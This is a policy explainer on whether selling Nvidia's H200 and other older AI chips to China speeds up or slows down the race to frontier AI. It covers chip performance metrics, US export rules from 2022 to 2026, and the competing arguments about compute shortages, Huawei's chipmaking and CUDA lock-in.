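# Does selling older AI chips to a rival speed up or slow down the race to frontier AI?

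## The chips, the export rules and what is being asked

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that trains and runs artificial intelligence models. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most capable accelerators, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's. Since October 2022 the US government has limited which accelerators Chinese customers may buy, and it has changed the limits several times. In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. Opponents expect such sales to give China computing power it can't get any other way. Supporters expect them to keep Chinese companies using American hardware and to hold back China's own chip industry. Both sides argue about a race to frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, but they do not always define that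 race the same way.

### What an accelerator does

Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images for games. Drawing an image means repeating one simple calculation for many points at once, so a GPU has a large number of small cores working side by side. AI models also need many simple calculations done at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that AI computation comes down to multiplying matrices and vectors, which are grids and lists of numbers. In 2017 Nvidia added circuits that could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in a single tick of the chip's clock, and later versions handle larger grids.

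To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and, after each batch, adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. A single chip could not finish a large run in a reasonable time, so developers divide the work among many. The biggest models now take tens or hundreds of thousands of the latest chips, according to Phillips-Robins (2025) in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment. The computing power for a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations.

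Running a finished model, called inference, takes much less arithmetic per request than training does, but a popular service answers many requests at once. Research also uses chips, and Phillips-Robins notes that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 computing power on research, not on training or serving its public models. A country short of chips therefore has to ration them among training, inference and research, and extra chips can go to whichever is most constrained.

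An accelerator needs fast access to memory as well as fast arithmetic, because its cores sit idle when data reaches them too slowly. A chatbot produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again. The speed of this step is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second. Arithmetic speed is more often the limit in training and in the initial reading of a user's question. To increase bandwidth, accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which few firms can make. It consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and connect to it over a very wide channel.

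Networking matters for a similar reason, because chips that share a model must keep exchanging intermediate results and sit idle when the links between them are slow. Nvidia lists a link speed of 900 gigabytes per second for each H200, and its servers normally connect eight of these chips. Its racks of newer Blackwell chips connect 72. The larger groups help most with serving a very big model quickly to many users. Most training does not need them, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the think tank Institute for Progress that opposes large sales.

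### How the rules measure a chip

US export rules rank chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \cdot \text{MAC\_TOPS} \cdot b$$

MAC_TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The factor of two is there because each step is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. $b$ is the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Fewer bits make arithmetic faster but less precise, so a chip's speed differs by number format. Regulators use the format that gives the highest TPP.

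For example, Nvidia advertises that the H200 performs 3,958 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, but that figure relies on a shortcut for data with many zeros, and the export rules don't count this shortcut. Without it, the speed is half that, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by eight bits gives a TPP of about 15,800.

The table compares the H200 with the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China, and with two newer products, the B300 and Rubin. The H20's speed comes from the Institute for Progress, the B300's figures from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, and Rubin's preliminary figures from Nvidia. TPP is calculated using the formula.

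| Chip | Generation | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper, cut down for China | 296 | 2,368 | – | – |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| B300 | Blackwell | 4,500 | 54,000 | 268 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Rubin | Rubin | 17,500 | 140,000 | 288 GB | 22 TB/s |

Comparing chip generations by TPP can be misleading. The B300 has 3.4 times the TPP of the H200 but is only 2.3 times as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. The difference comes from the B300's very fast 4-bit mode, which the H200 lacks. In December 2025 the Institute for Progress knew of no frontier company that was fully using that mode in training, though it expected some to try in 2026. TPP is also a poor guide to inference performance. The H20 has a very low TPP but still offers good value for some inference work.

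A buyer can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress estimates that a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s working at 8 bits. It finds that costs are roughly equal for many inference tasks, though Blackwell chips such as the B300 have a cost advantage of up to five times on the tasks that suit them best. Its server specifications imply that H200s use about 50 percent more electricity for the same 8-bit arithmetic, which matters less in a country with plenty of power.

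Effective compute matters most in the end. It is the useful computing power that an actor can apply to AI, after allowing for chip performance, memory, networking, electricity and software. A chip's specifications are a poor guide to effective compute when its software is weak. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip in late 2025, has roughly 80 percent of the H200's TPP. But McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it performed only 60 percent as well as the H100, which does arithmetic at the same speed as the H200.

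In this debate, an older chip is one at least a generation behind the seller's best. The H200 came out in March 2024 and fell a generation behind when Blackwell went on sale. It is now two behind, because Nvidia's Vera Rubin system has shipped, as the company announced in November 2026. The H200 is still useful. At the end of 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters relied mainly on chips from its generation, Hopper, by the Institute for Progress' count. In the same report, the institute found that developers had kept using past generations to train frontier models for about four years. That period is ending about now for the original Hopper design of 2022, but the H200, a later version with better memory, may last longer.

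### US policy from 2022 to January 2026

The rules of October 2022 restricted a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. McGuire describes the aim as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. The company responded with the A800 and H800, which were nearly as fast at arithmetic but had slower connections, so they were legal to sell. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s in the work that made it famous.

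A revised rule in 2023 stopped sales of those chips as well. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, by January 2025 the rules also considered performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Controls applied to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 if their density was at least 1.6, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density was at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below these thresholds. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its large area keeps its density below 3.2.

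The H20 was still legal to export when Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to *Regulations and Implications of Selling NVIDIA's H200 Chips*. The administration halted sales in April but later allowed them again. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, dates the reversal to August, and by September the Chinese government had forbidden its firms to buy the chip. In the autumn Trump refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A, a Blackwell chip with about half the performance of the B300.

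On December 8, 2025, Trump decided to allow sales of the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Commerce Department wrote the policy into regulation on January 15, 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, subject to conditions on volume, supply and security. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

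Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip available in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best one that Nvidia could export under the 2025 thresholds, and that allowing the H200 reduced the ratio to 3.54. (They use a slightly higher speed for the B300 than the table does.) The ratio would also have been 3.54 under the original 2022 rules, because those rules allowed the H800, which kept its full arithmetic speed despite having slower connections. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China despite having permission to sell them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

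### Two effects that pull in opposite directions

The direct effect of a sale is the change it causes in each side's compute. The buyer normally gains compute quickly, since a company can put delivered chips to work within months. The gain may be smaller than the shipment, however. Phillips-Robins points out that some Chinese developers already obtain Nvidia chips through smugglers or rent them in data centres abroad, so a modest legal sale would partly replace compute they would have had anyway. The seller's side can lose compute, because Hopper and Blackwell chips draw on much of the same memory and manufacturing capacity. When that capacity is full, making chips for China can mean making fewer for American customers.

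The substitution effect is the change in the rival's own chipmaking caused by its ability or inability to buy chips abroad. If Alibaba or Tencent can buy H200s, Huawei may lose orders, along with the revenue for its next design and the reports from demanding users that help it fix its software. Phillips-Robins writes that the Trump administration hopes for this outcome. Refusing to sell has the opposite effect. Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that restrictions give the sanctioned country strong reasons to develop alternatives.

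A sale adds to China's compute immediately, but it may reduce compute later by taking orders from Chinese chipmakers, which would then build fewer factories and finish new designs later. Because the imported chips wear out or fall behind within a few years, the same sale could leave China with more compute in 2027 and less in 2032. Whether that trade-off favors the United States depends partly on when the most important advances in AI happen, which neither side of the debate knows.

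The answer also depends on whether Nvidia's sales in China would replace sales of Chinese chips, which is known as the substitution effect. The Institute for Progress doubts that they would. It argues that Chinese factories cannot produce enough accelerators to meet demand, so Huawei would sell everything it could make with or without Nvidia in the market, and that the Chinese government can order companies to buy domestic chips in any case. On this view, imports add to China's total supply. ITIF interprets the government's preference for domestic chips differently. It argues that Beijing wanted to support its own chipmakers and that the American ban was doing that for it.

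The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* surveys the debate among Chinese commentators over whether to buy the H200. One camp wants the best available GPUs to speed up Chinese AI. Sceptics warn of sliding back into a dependence that China has only just escaped, and cite the H20 as proof that Washington can withdraw its permission at any time.

### Four meanings of "speeding up the race"

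Suppose that the size of both effects were known. People could still disagree about whether a sale had sped up the race, because the phrase covers at least four outcomes:

- the rival's speed, or how quickly the best Chinese models improve;
- the leader's lead, or how many months ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now;
- the pace of the world frontier, or how quickly the best models anywhere improve;
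- the safety margin, or the time and resources that a developer can spend on reducing risk without losing its position.

The speed of China's progress, the size of the American lead, the pace of the world frontier and the safety margin are only loosely connected. China's models can improve faster while the American lead stays the same, if American models speed up equally. As long as American companies set the world frontier, faster progress by a follower moves it only if the leaders hurry in response or learn something from the follower's work. The safety margin depends partly on the lead, since a company two years ahead can delay longer than one two weeks ahead without being overtaken. It also depends on how the company uses that time, because a leader that uses all of it to build stronger models gains no safety from being ahead.

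During a chip shortage, a sale to China can speed up Chinese developers while slowing progress at the frontier. If factories are running at full capacity, Nvidia might use part of its share to make H200s for China instead of Blackwell chips for American laboratories. (The January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that they are not doing this.) Chinese developers would then move faster, and American developers, who are at the frontier, would have fewer chips and move more slowly, so the American lead would shrink. Someone concerned mainly with Chinese capability would say the sale had sped up the race, while someone worried about how soon anyone builds the most dangerous systems would say it had slowed the race a little.

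## The case that selling older chips strengthens the rival

Most opponents of H200 sales worry above all about the American lead. They argue that China would gain a great deal of compute from the sales while its chipmakers would lose very little business. Analysts at the Institute for Progress, the Council on Foreign Relations and another American think tank, the Atlantic Council, have all made this case. So have Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. The argument has five premises:

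- Chinese AI developers are short of compute more than of anything else.
- Enough older chips, joined together, can do the work of fewer new ones.
- China's chip output depends on how much manufacturing equipment and memory it can get, since customers are plentiful.
- Beijing will pay for a domestic chip industry whatever Washington does.
- With chips to spare, China could sell AI computing to other countries.

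### The shortage of compute

McGuire argues that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, which leaves hardware as the one clear American advantage. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, he notes that China's premier, Li Qiang, and DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, have publicly named US chip controls as China's biggest constraint in AI. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called limited computing resources "the most severe problem" in May 2025, according to Semafor's *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*. In The Wire China's interview *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan says the United States is "essentially solving China's problem for it" by selling the H200.

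Chinese officials and executives have a reason to blame foreign controls when their models trail, so Chinese companies' chip purchases are better evidence of a shortage than public complaints. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. Even with those chips, the shortage continues. In late November 2026, Tencent and Alibaba were warning of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*). Chinese companies clearly want many more chips than they can get, but it is harder to say how much better their models would be with them.

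### Joining older chips together

Sullivan says the Biden administration decided that a one-generation lag was not enough of a restriction, because a buyer can make up for slower chips with more of them. "One single H200 chip doesn't actually matter," McGuire said at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* (2025). In his view, everything depends on how many China can put together.

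The Institute for Progress publishes the inputs behind its estimate that training on H200s costs about 50 percent more. A server with eight B300s performs 36 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, and one with eight H200s performs 16 quadrillion. Matching one B300 server therefore takes 2.25 H200 servers. At the rental prices the institute uses, $41.24 and $22.58, those 2.25 servers cost 1.23 times as much as the B300 server. Networking costs rise with the number of chips, so they are 2.25 times as high, and energy costs are 1.52 times as high. In a typical B300 cluster, servers account for 71 percent of the cost, networking for 19 percent and energy for 10 percent:

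$$0.71 \times 1.23 + 0.19 \times 2.25 + 0.10 \times 1.52 \approx 1.45$$

A government that wants a frontier model badly enough can pay an extra 45 or 50 percent, and the institute expects Beijing to cover part of the extra cost.

The institute puts Blackwell's inference advantage over the H200 at about 1.7 times per dollar, although Nvidia advertises a Blackwell system as having 30 times the H200's performance. The institute divides Nvidia's figure by three factors: 2 for running Blackwell at 4 bits and the H200 at 8, 3.5 for a test that uses poorly networked H200s, and about 2.5 for Blackwell's higher price.

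The networking adjustment is the shakiest of the three. It assumes that China could link H200s in groups much larger than eight. Nvidia once advertised equipment that did this for 256 Hopper chips, but it no longer appears to sell such a system. Industry experts told the institute that without the larger groups, serving a typical large model at commercial speeds would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much on H200s. The argument is also weaker for training if American developers learn to train fully at 4 bits, because a dollar spent on an H200 cluster will then buy only about a fifth as much training as one spent on B300s. The argument from joining chips together is therefore strongest for training at 8 bits and weakens as Blackwell's newer features come into use.

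Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, uses the same reasoning to argue against the controls. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026), he considers them futile because China can use its other advantages to combine chips on a large scale. Chinese companies already combine domestic chips this way, but they need enough chips to do so. McGuire expects Huawei to build fewer than 5,000 of its 384-chip CloudMatrix systems by 2027, even on generous assumptions about its output.

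### Why orders would not produce more Chinese chips

Chinese chipmakers cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes to print the finest circuits. McGuire argues that these and other equipment controls have left SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, stuck with a process that Nvidia last used for an AI chip in 2020. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) identify high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottleneck in Huawei's output. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could have had up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but only enough memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

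This matters because of what it implies about the substitution effect. Suppose that Chinese buyers want $Q$ units of compute in a year, that Chinese factories can make at most $K$, and that imports supply $M$. If buyers treat the two kinds of chip as interchangeable, domestic output is

$$\min(K,\; Q - M)$$

As long as imports $M$ are smaller than $Q - K$, the gap between demand and domestic capacity, the factories still sell everything they can make. The crowd-out ratio, the domestic output China forgoes for each unit it imports, is then zero, so every imported chip is a net gain. Imports displace Huawei's chips only once they have filled that gap.

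The formula takes capacity as given, which is reasonable for one year but not for five. Capacity also depends on export controls, which have gaps. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled 7 million Samsung HBM chips in the month before the United States restricted them in December 2024. Chinese companies have since used loopholes to obtain more, along with tools to make their own. The Institute for Progress acknowledges in a note that its forecast of low Chinese output holds only if the United States and its allies maintain and strengthen their equipment controls. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Congress is likely to strengthen these controls by the end of the year with the MATCH Act, which would stop ASML from selling China any immersion lithography machines, the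 class below extreme ultraviolet.

Chip sales could also weaken controls on chipmaking equipment. McGuire recalled at the briefing that before Washington restricted advanced chips, allied governments asked why they should withhold the equipment if China could buy the chips. Michael Horowitz, another fellow at the Council, fears they will ask this again. If they then relax their controls, chip sales meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking would instead help it get better tools.

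American buyers could also lose chips. Mowshowitz argues in *Selling H200s to China Is Unwise and Unpopular* that every chip made for China is one an American company would have bought. Events in early 2026 partly support him. Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by March, the Institute for Progress reports, and when it paused production to wait for Beijing's approval, it moved the capacity to its Vera Rubin line for American customers.

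### The charge that denial teaches self-reliance

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that depriving China of American chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. Opponents of sales reply that China decided to do this long ago. Jessica Brandt said at the Council's briefing that Beijing committed itself to domestic chips for strategic reasons, and that neither selling nor renting chips to China will change that commitment. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he is leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70 percent self-sufficiency across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028.

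The Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* describes the H200 as a bridge that would let Chinese companies compete until domestic chips reached parity, when they would almost certainly drop Nvidia. Horowitz adds that flooding China's market to drive out domestic investment has failed in every other product category for 20 to 30 years. That sweeping claim doesn't settle the matter, because subsidies can keep an industry alive without making it grow as fast as it would with the whole domestic market.

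Opponents of chip sales have a harder case to make on software. A complete ban on American chips might lead Beijing to give DeepSeek's engineers more of Huawei's chips, and they are better placed than a government office to improve Huawei's software. The Institute for Progress calls this plausible, but points out that Beijing has already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips, and that a training run failed as a result. The institute also argues that better software would be of little use if Huawei could not make enough chips to run it on.

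The Council's experts do not deny that controls encourage substitutes. Horowitz said controls "generally buy you time" but do not stop a country permanently. His colleague Zongyuan Zoe Liu thinks Washington's habit of imposing restrictions and then relaxing them has pushed China towards self-reliance. These concessions matter less to someone mainly concerned with AI. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are meant to widen the gap in computing power, so a growing Chinese chip industry does not by itself show that they have failed.

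Sullivan replies to those who call the controls futile that Beijing wants them removed "because they are effective." Beijing's objections are limited evidence of this, because a government might also object to controls that were merely expensive or humiliating. They also don't show whether the controls will still be slowing China down in ten years. Brandt has a more practical proposal for keeping China dependent, which is to rent it computing power instead of selling it chips. A supplier can cut off rented access at any time and can bargain again at each renewal. Washington has since moved the other way, barring Chinese companies in November 2026 from renting large quantities of the chips they may not buy.

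### Chinese data centres in other countries

In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence of a large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company owned and operated. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on data centres as their Chinese competitors, and he attributed most of the difference to China's shortage of chips. The 35,000 Blackwell chips that the United States planned to sell to the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had as much processing power as half of Huawei's output for the year, on a high estimate of that output.

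Large imports could change this. Chinese cloud companies could install American chips abroad, or use them at home and export the Huawei chips they no longer needed. Either would let Beijing offer developing countries subsidized data centres as an "AI Belt and Road", extending its global programme of infrastructure lending and construction. Supporters of sales also want American technology to dominate abroad, but McGuire objects that American chips running Chinese models on a Chinese cloud would not achieve that. Mowshowitz doubts that using a country's chips ties anyone to its models, since Anthropic runs its own models on three kinds of chip.

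This part of the case doesn't fit easily with the rest. If Chinese companies are as short of compute as opponents of sales believe, they will want to use almost every chip at home. They would have many to spare only if imports were enormous, or if Beijing accepted a worse shortage at home to gain influence abroad. The Institute for Progress treats imports beyond domestic demand as a worst case.

### What the conclusion depends on

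The argument could be almost as strong without the point about overseas data centres, because a sale would still strengthen AI developers inside China. It could also hold if H200s turned out to be poor value for frontier training, because Chinese companies also need chips for research and for serving users, and an H200 is better for both than anything they can buy from Huawei.

The argument depends on China's shortage of compute and the limit on its chip production. If Chinese developers had enough chips, more would do little for their models, and if Huawei could meet demand, an imported chip might replace one of its own. Beijing's willingness to fund domestic chipmaking whatever happens matters mostly for the 2030s, when any slowdown in the industry would begin to show.

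Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) models what would happen if Washington ended H200 licences, stopped smuggling and restricted remote access. The American compute advantage in 2027 would double, which fits the opponents' case, but the model does not separate the effect of ending the licences from that of the other two measures. By 2030 the result depends mainly on how fast China expands its own chip production. Sullivan himself says "the story is yet to be fully written" about the long-run effect on AI.

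Several opponents have said what would make a sale acceptable or even sensible. McGuire says a small enough number of chips would do less strategic harm. That was roughly the situation by July 2026, since US officials told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). McGuire also accepts that sales would be logical if AI proved much less important than people expect. The best defence Horowitz could offer was that competition in AI may last a generation, so no single chip would matter very much. Mowshowitz could think of only two things that would keep the decision from being terrible. China might refuse the chips, or the chips might contain a secret means of remote control, though he had no reason to believe they did.

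Evidence about Chinese chipmakers would test the argument more directly. If Huawei had finished accelerators it could not sell, supply would no longer limit its output. If SMIC cancelled a planned factory because Alibaba and Tencent had bought H200s, that would count against the belief that Beijing builds chip factories at the same pace whether or not Chinese companies can buy American chips.

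## The case that selling older chips keeps the rival dependent

David Sacks, who supported the H200 decision as White House AI adviser, wanted American chips to compete with Huawei's in China. He had made the same argument for the weaker H20 in July 2025, saying that selling it would "deprive Huawei" of market share, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). In December he told Bloomberg (2025) that taking business from Huawei with "lagging chips" had been part of the plan, and that Beijing seemed to have figured this out.

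Sacks told the radio host Hugh Hewitt (2025), in *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*, that selling China older chips would leave Huawei less revenue to expand, keep China's several hundred thousand AI developers on Nvidia's software, and delay Huawei's first exports of cheap chips. Jensen Huang, ITIF and Brookings make much the same case.

Selling older chips resembles earlier US export policy. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, quoted in *The biggest fear in the AI race* (Albergotti, 2025), says the United States managed technology exports for decades on a "sliding scale". It kept the most advanced technology for itself and sold older technology, which gave other countries less reason to develop alternatives. Albergotti reports that the White House meant to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best chips and "hooked" on American technology.

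The Biden administration preferred a fixed limit. According to Rhodium Group, the Trump administration objects that a fixed limit gives Huawei the Chinese market as soon as Huawei can match the best chip Nvidia may sell there. By that logic, Washington has to keep raising the limit. But the January 2026 rule set a fixed limit, and Huawei's 910C is already not far below the H200 in total processing performance (TPP).

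### What a chipmaker gets from its customers

Customers' orders pay for a chipmaker's next design and help it raise money for production. Domestic chips made up about 35 percent of China's market for data-centre accelerators in 2024, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Firms MetaX, Moore Threads See IPO Plans Move Forward* (2025). Their share had passed half by July 2026, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). Cambricon, a Chinese competitor of Huawei, earned 1 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 after losing 530 million a year earlier, and it expected its annual revenue to more than quadruple, according to TrendForce. In July 2026 another competitor, Biren, was selling about $892 million of new shares to increase production, The Next Web (2026) reported.

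Some of this growth would have happened without export controls, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in blaming the controls. Mowshowitz warns in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang is "doubtless talking his agenda and book." But Moore Threads and MetaX, Chinese GPU designers whose interests are the opposite of Nvidia's, describe the same effect. When they prepared to sell shares, both said that US restrictions were pushing Chinese customers towards domestic chips, according to Jon Peddie Research. They also called the sanctions a significant risk. Washington had put Moore Threads on its Entity List, the list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods, which cut the company off from TSMC.

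Customers also find bugs for Huawei to fix. McMahon, in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, quotes an intern at a Chinese company that was short of computing power and let its interns use only Huawei's Ascend 910B. The intern kept hitting bugs that had no solution online, needed Huawei's engineers to fix some of them, and then published the lessons for other users. If the company had had enough H200s, the intern might not have had to use the Ascend, and Huawei would have lost that testing. Huawei has also sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek to help them convert their code, much as Nvidia did for its own early customers.

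Manufacturing also improves with practice. A factory's yield, the share of its chips that work, usually rises as engineers process more silicon wafers and trace the defects, so a factory with fewer orders gets less practice.

Chinese chipmakers probably would not have lost many orders to imports in 2026, though. China Money Network's *China's Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts the year's domestic supply at 3.5 million chips and demand at more than 5 million. With so many buyers waiting, Huawei's factories would get just as much practice whether or not Alibaba bought H200s.

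Huawei could still lose its most useful customers. If the best AI laboratories bought H200s, Huawei's chips would go to companies that use them for less demanding work and report fewer faults. H200 sales could therefore slow the improvement of Huawei's software without reducing the number of chips it sells. During a shortage, this makes the argument about learning stronger than the one about revenue, but the effect on learning is much harder to measure.

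### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

CUDA, the software that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for general computing, works only on those chips. When Nvidia released it in 2007, the company had to attract programmers and buyers at the same time, since each group was waiting for the other. McMahon explains that Nvidia made CUDA work on gaming cards that many people already owned, gave the software away and helped scientists convert their programs. It later added libraries of ready-made code tuned to run fast on its chips.

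Huang describes a feedback loop in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls, AI Factories* (2025). The more Nvidia chips are in use, the more developers write software for them, which makes the chips more useful and increases Nvidia's sales. He estimates that half the world's AI developers are in China, so losing them would weaken the loop and could start a similar one around Huawei's chips.

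A developer who leaves CUDA usually has to rewrite a lot of code, replace Nvidia's libraries with less mature ones and do without a large community that answers questions. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026) reports one researcher's estimate that moving an established operation to Huawei's Ascend chips could add at least 50 percent to a project's time and expense.

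Suppose a project would cost 100 on Nvidia chips and converting its software would cost 50. The company saves money by switching only if Huawei's chips can do the work for less than 50. Once it has converted, it has a reason to stay with Huawei at any cost below 100, and even above that if going back would require another conversion. A ban makes companies pay the 50, and they don't get it back when the ban ends. This is why ITIF warns that developers who switch may not want to return.

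Huawei has been trying to make it easier for developers to switch to its Ascend chips. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free framework that normally passes their instructions to CUDA. A Huawei add-on called torch_npu passes them to Ascend chips instead, according to *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. In August 2025 Huawei also announced that it would open-source CANN, its equivalent of CUDA. Developers still report serious problems with CANN, and McMahon notes that changes to PyTorch can break the add-on because nobody runs automated tests on the two together.

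AI agents that write code could make switching even easier. The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* calls these agents and the shift to inference the first credible threats to CUDA. But the agents need working machines to test their code on. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD engineers' main complaint is a lack of stable GPU clusters, which also keeps them from getting the full benefit of coding agents. Huawei would have the same problem if its chips were scarce or unreliable.

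CUDA ties developers to Nvidia less for inference than for training. A developer can train a model on Nvidia chips, save it in the standard ONNX format and run it on Ascend chips, although some operations do not convert cleanly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Fragmented ecosystems and limited supply*, DeepSeek reportedly returned to Nvidia for training after its failed run on Ascend chips, but used Ascend chips for inference. Li finds that Nvidia still dominates frontier training in China despite its smaller market share. But Shen (2026) reports in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that more Chinese laboratories are trying domestic chips for the earlier phases of training.

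Chinese developers can also stay on CUDA without the H200. China Money Network reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have been buying Nvidia's gaming and workstation chips, and that Chinese companies have ordered more than two million of a forthcoming model. These purchases suggest that the companies want to keep using CUDA, though in a shortage they would also buy whatever they could get. Selling H200s might therefore add little to a dependence that weaker chips already maintain.

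### Paying for Nvidia's next generation

ITIF argues that sales to China help pay for research into Nvidia's next chips, and it opposes the US government's 25 percent fee partly because the fee takes some of that money. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that H200 sales in China could bring in $10 billion a year if Beijing allowed them.

More money might not improve Nvidia's chips much. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Huang why Nvidia, with all its resources, didn't develop several very different kinds of chip at once. "Oh, we could," Huang replied. "It's just that we don't have a better idea." Revenue from China would matter more if American spending on AI fell and Nvidia had to cut its research.

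### Slowing Huawei without slowing Chinese AI

Chinese developers choose Nvidia over Huawei because Nvidia's chips help them more, so a loss for Huawei can be a gain for Chinese AI. Supporters of sales sometimes treat it as a loss for both. The better an H200 is for training models, the more likely it is to displace an Ascend chip, and the more it helps the Chinese company that buys it. When DeepSeek returned to Nvidia, Huawei lost a demanding customer, and DeepSeek could train on hardware that suited it better.

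Patel asked Huang how he could say that China would do just as well without Nvidia's chips if those chips were good enough to beat Huawei's there. Huang replied that buyers with no better choice will "take the only choice" they have. That explains why a ban sends customers to Huawei, but not why better chips wouldn't help those customers build better AI. Huang then said Nvidia's chips were better because they were easier to program, and added, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" Chips that are easier to program would also save Chinese developers time.

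Huang's main defence is that China already has enough compute. He told Patel that Chinese chips were roughly equal to Nvidia's Hopper generation. He also said China had plenty of the kind of compute used to train Mythos Preview, Anthropic's newly announced model that could find serious security flaws in widely used software. ITIF argued in 2025 that China had a surplus of computing capacity and did not need the H200 to compete.

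If they are right, an H200 adds little to Chinese AI. But Chinese companies with a surplus would be unlikely to buy enough H200s to hurt Huawei, and the later shortage makes a general surplus hard to believe. Patel also objected that more compute never stops being useful. Extra chips can train a better model or run more copies of an existing one, and he thought a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand.

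Sales would slow Chinese AI overall only if China later lost more from a weaker chip industry than it gained from the imports. The United States could also wait until China depended on American chips and then cut it off. ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* discusses Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's hope that China will become "addicted" to American technology, how dependent China would let itself become, and whether Washington could ever use that dependence. A cut-off would stop new deliveries, but the chips already in Chinese data centres would keep running. It would do the most harm if Chinese chipmakers had fallen well behind by then, but Beijing can subsidize them to prevent that.

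The quantity sold also matters. White House officials told Albergotti that H200 sales would be too small for Chinese cloud companies to threaten American ones abroad. Sales that small would not take much business from Huawei either.

### Keeping the world on American technology

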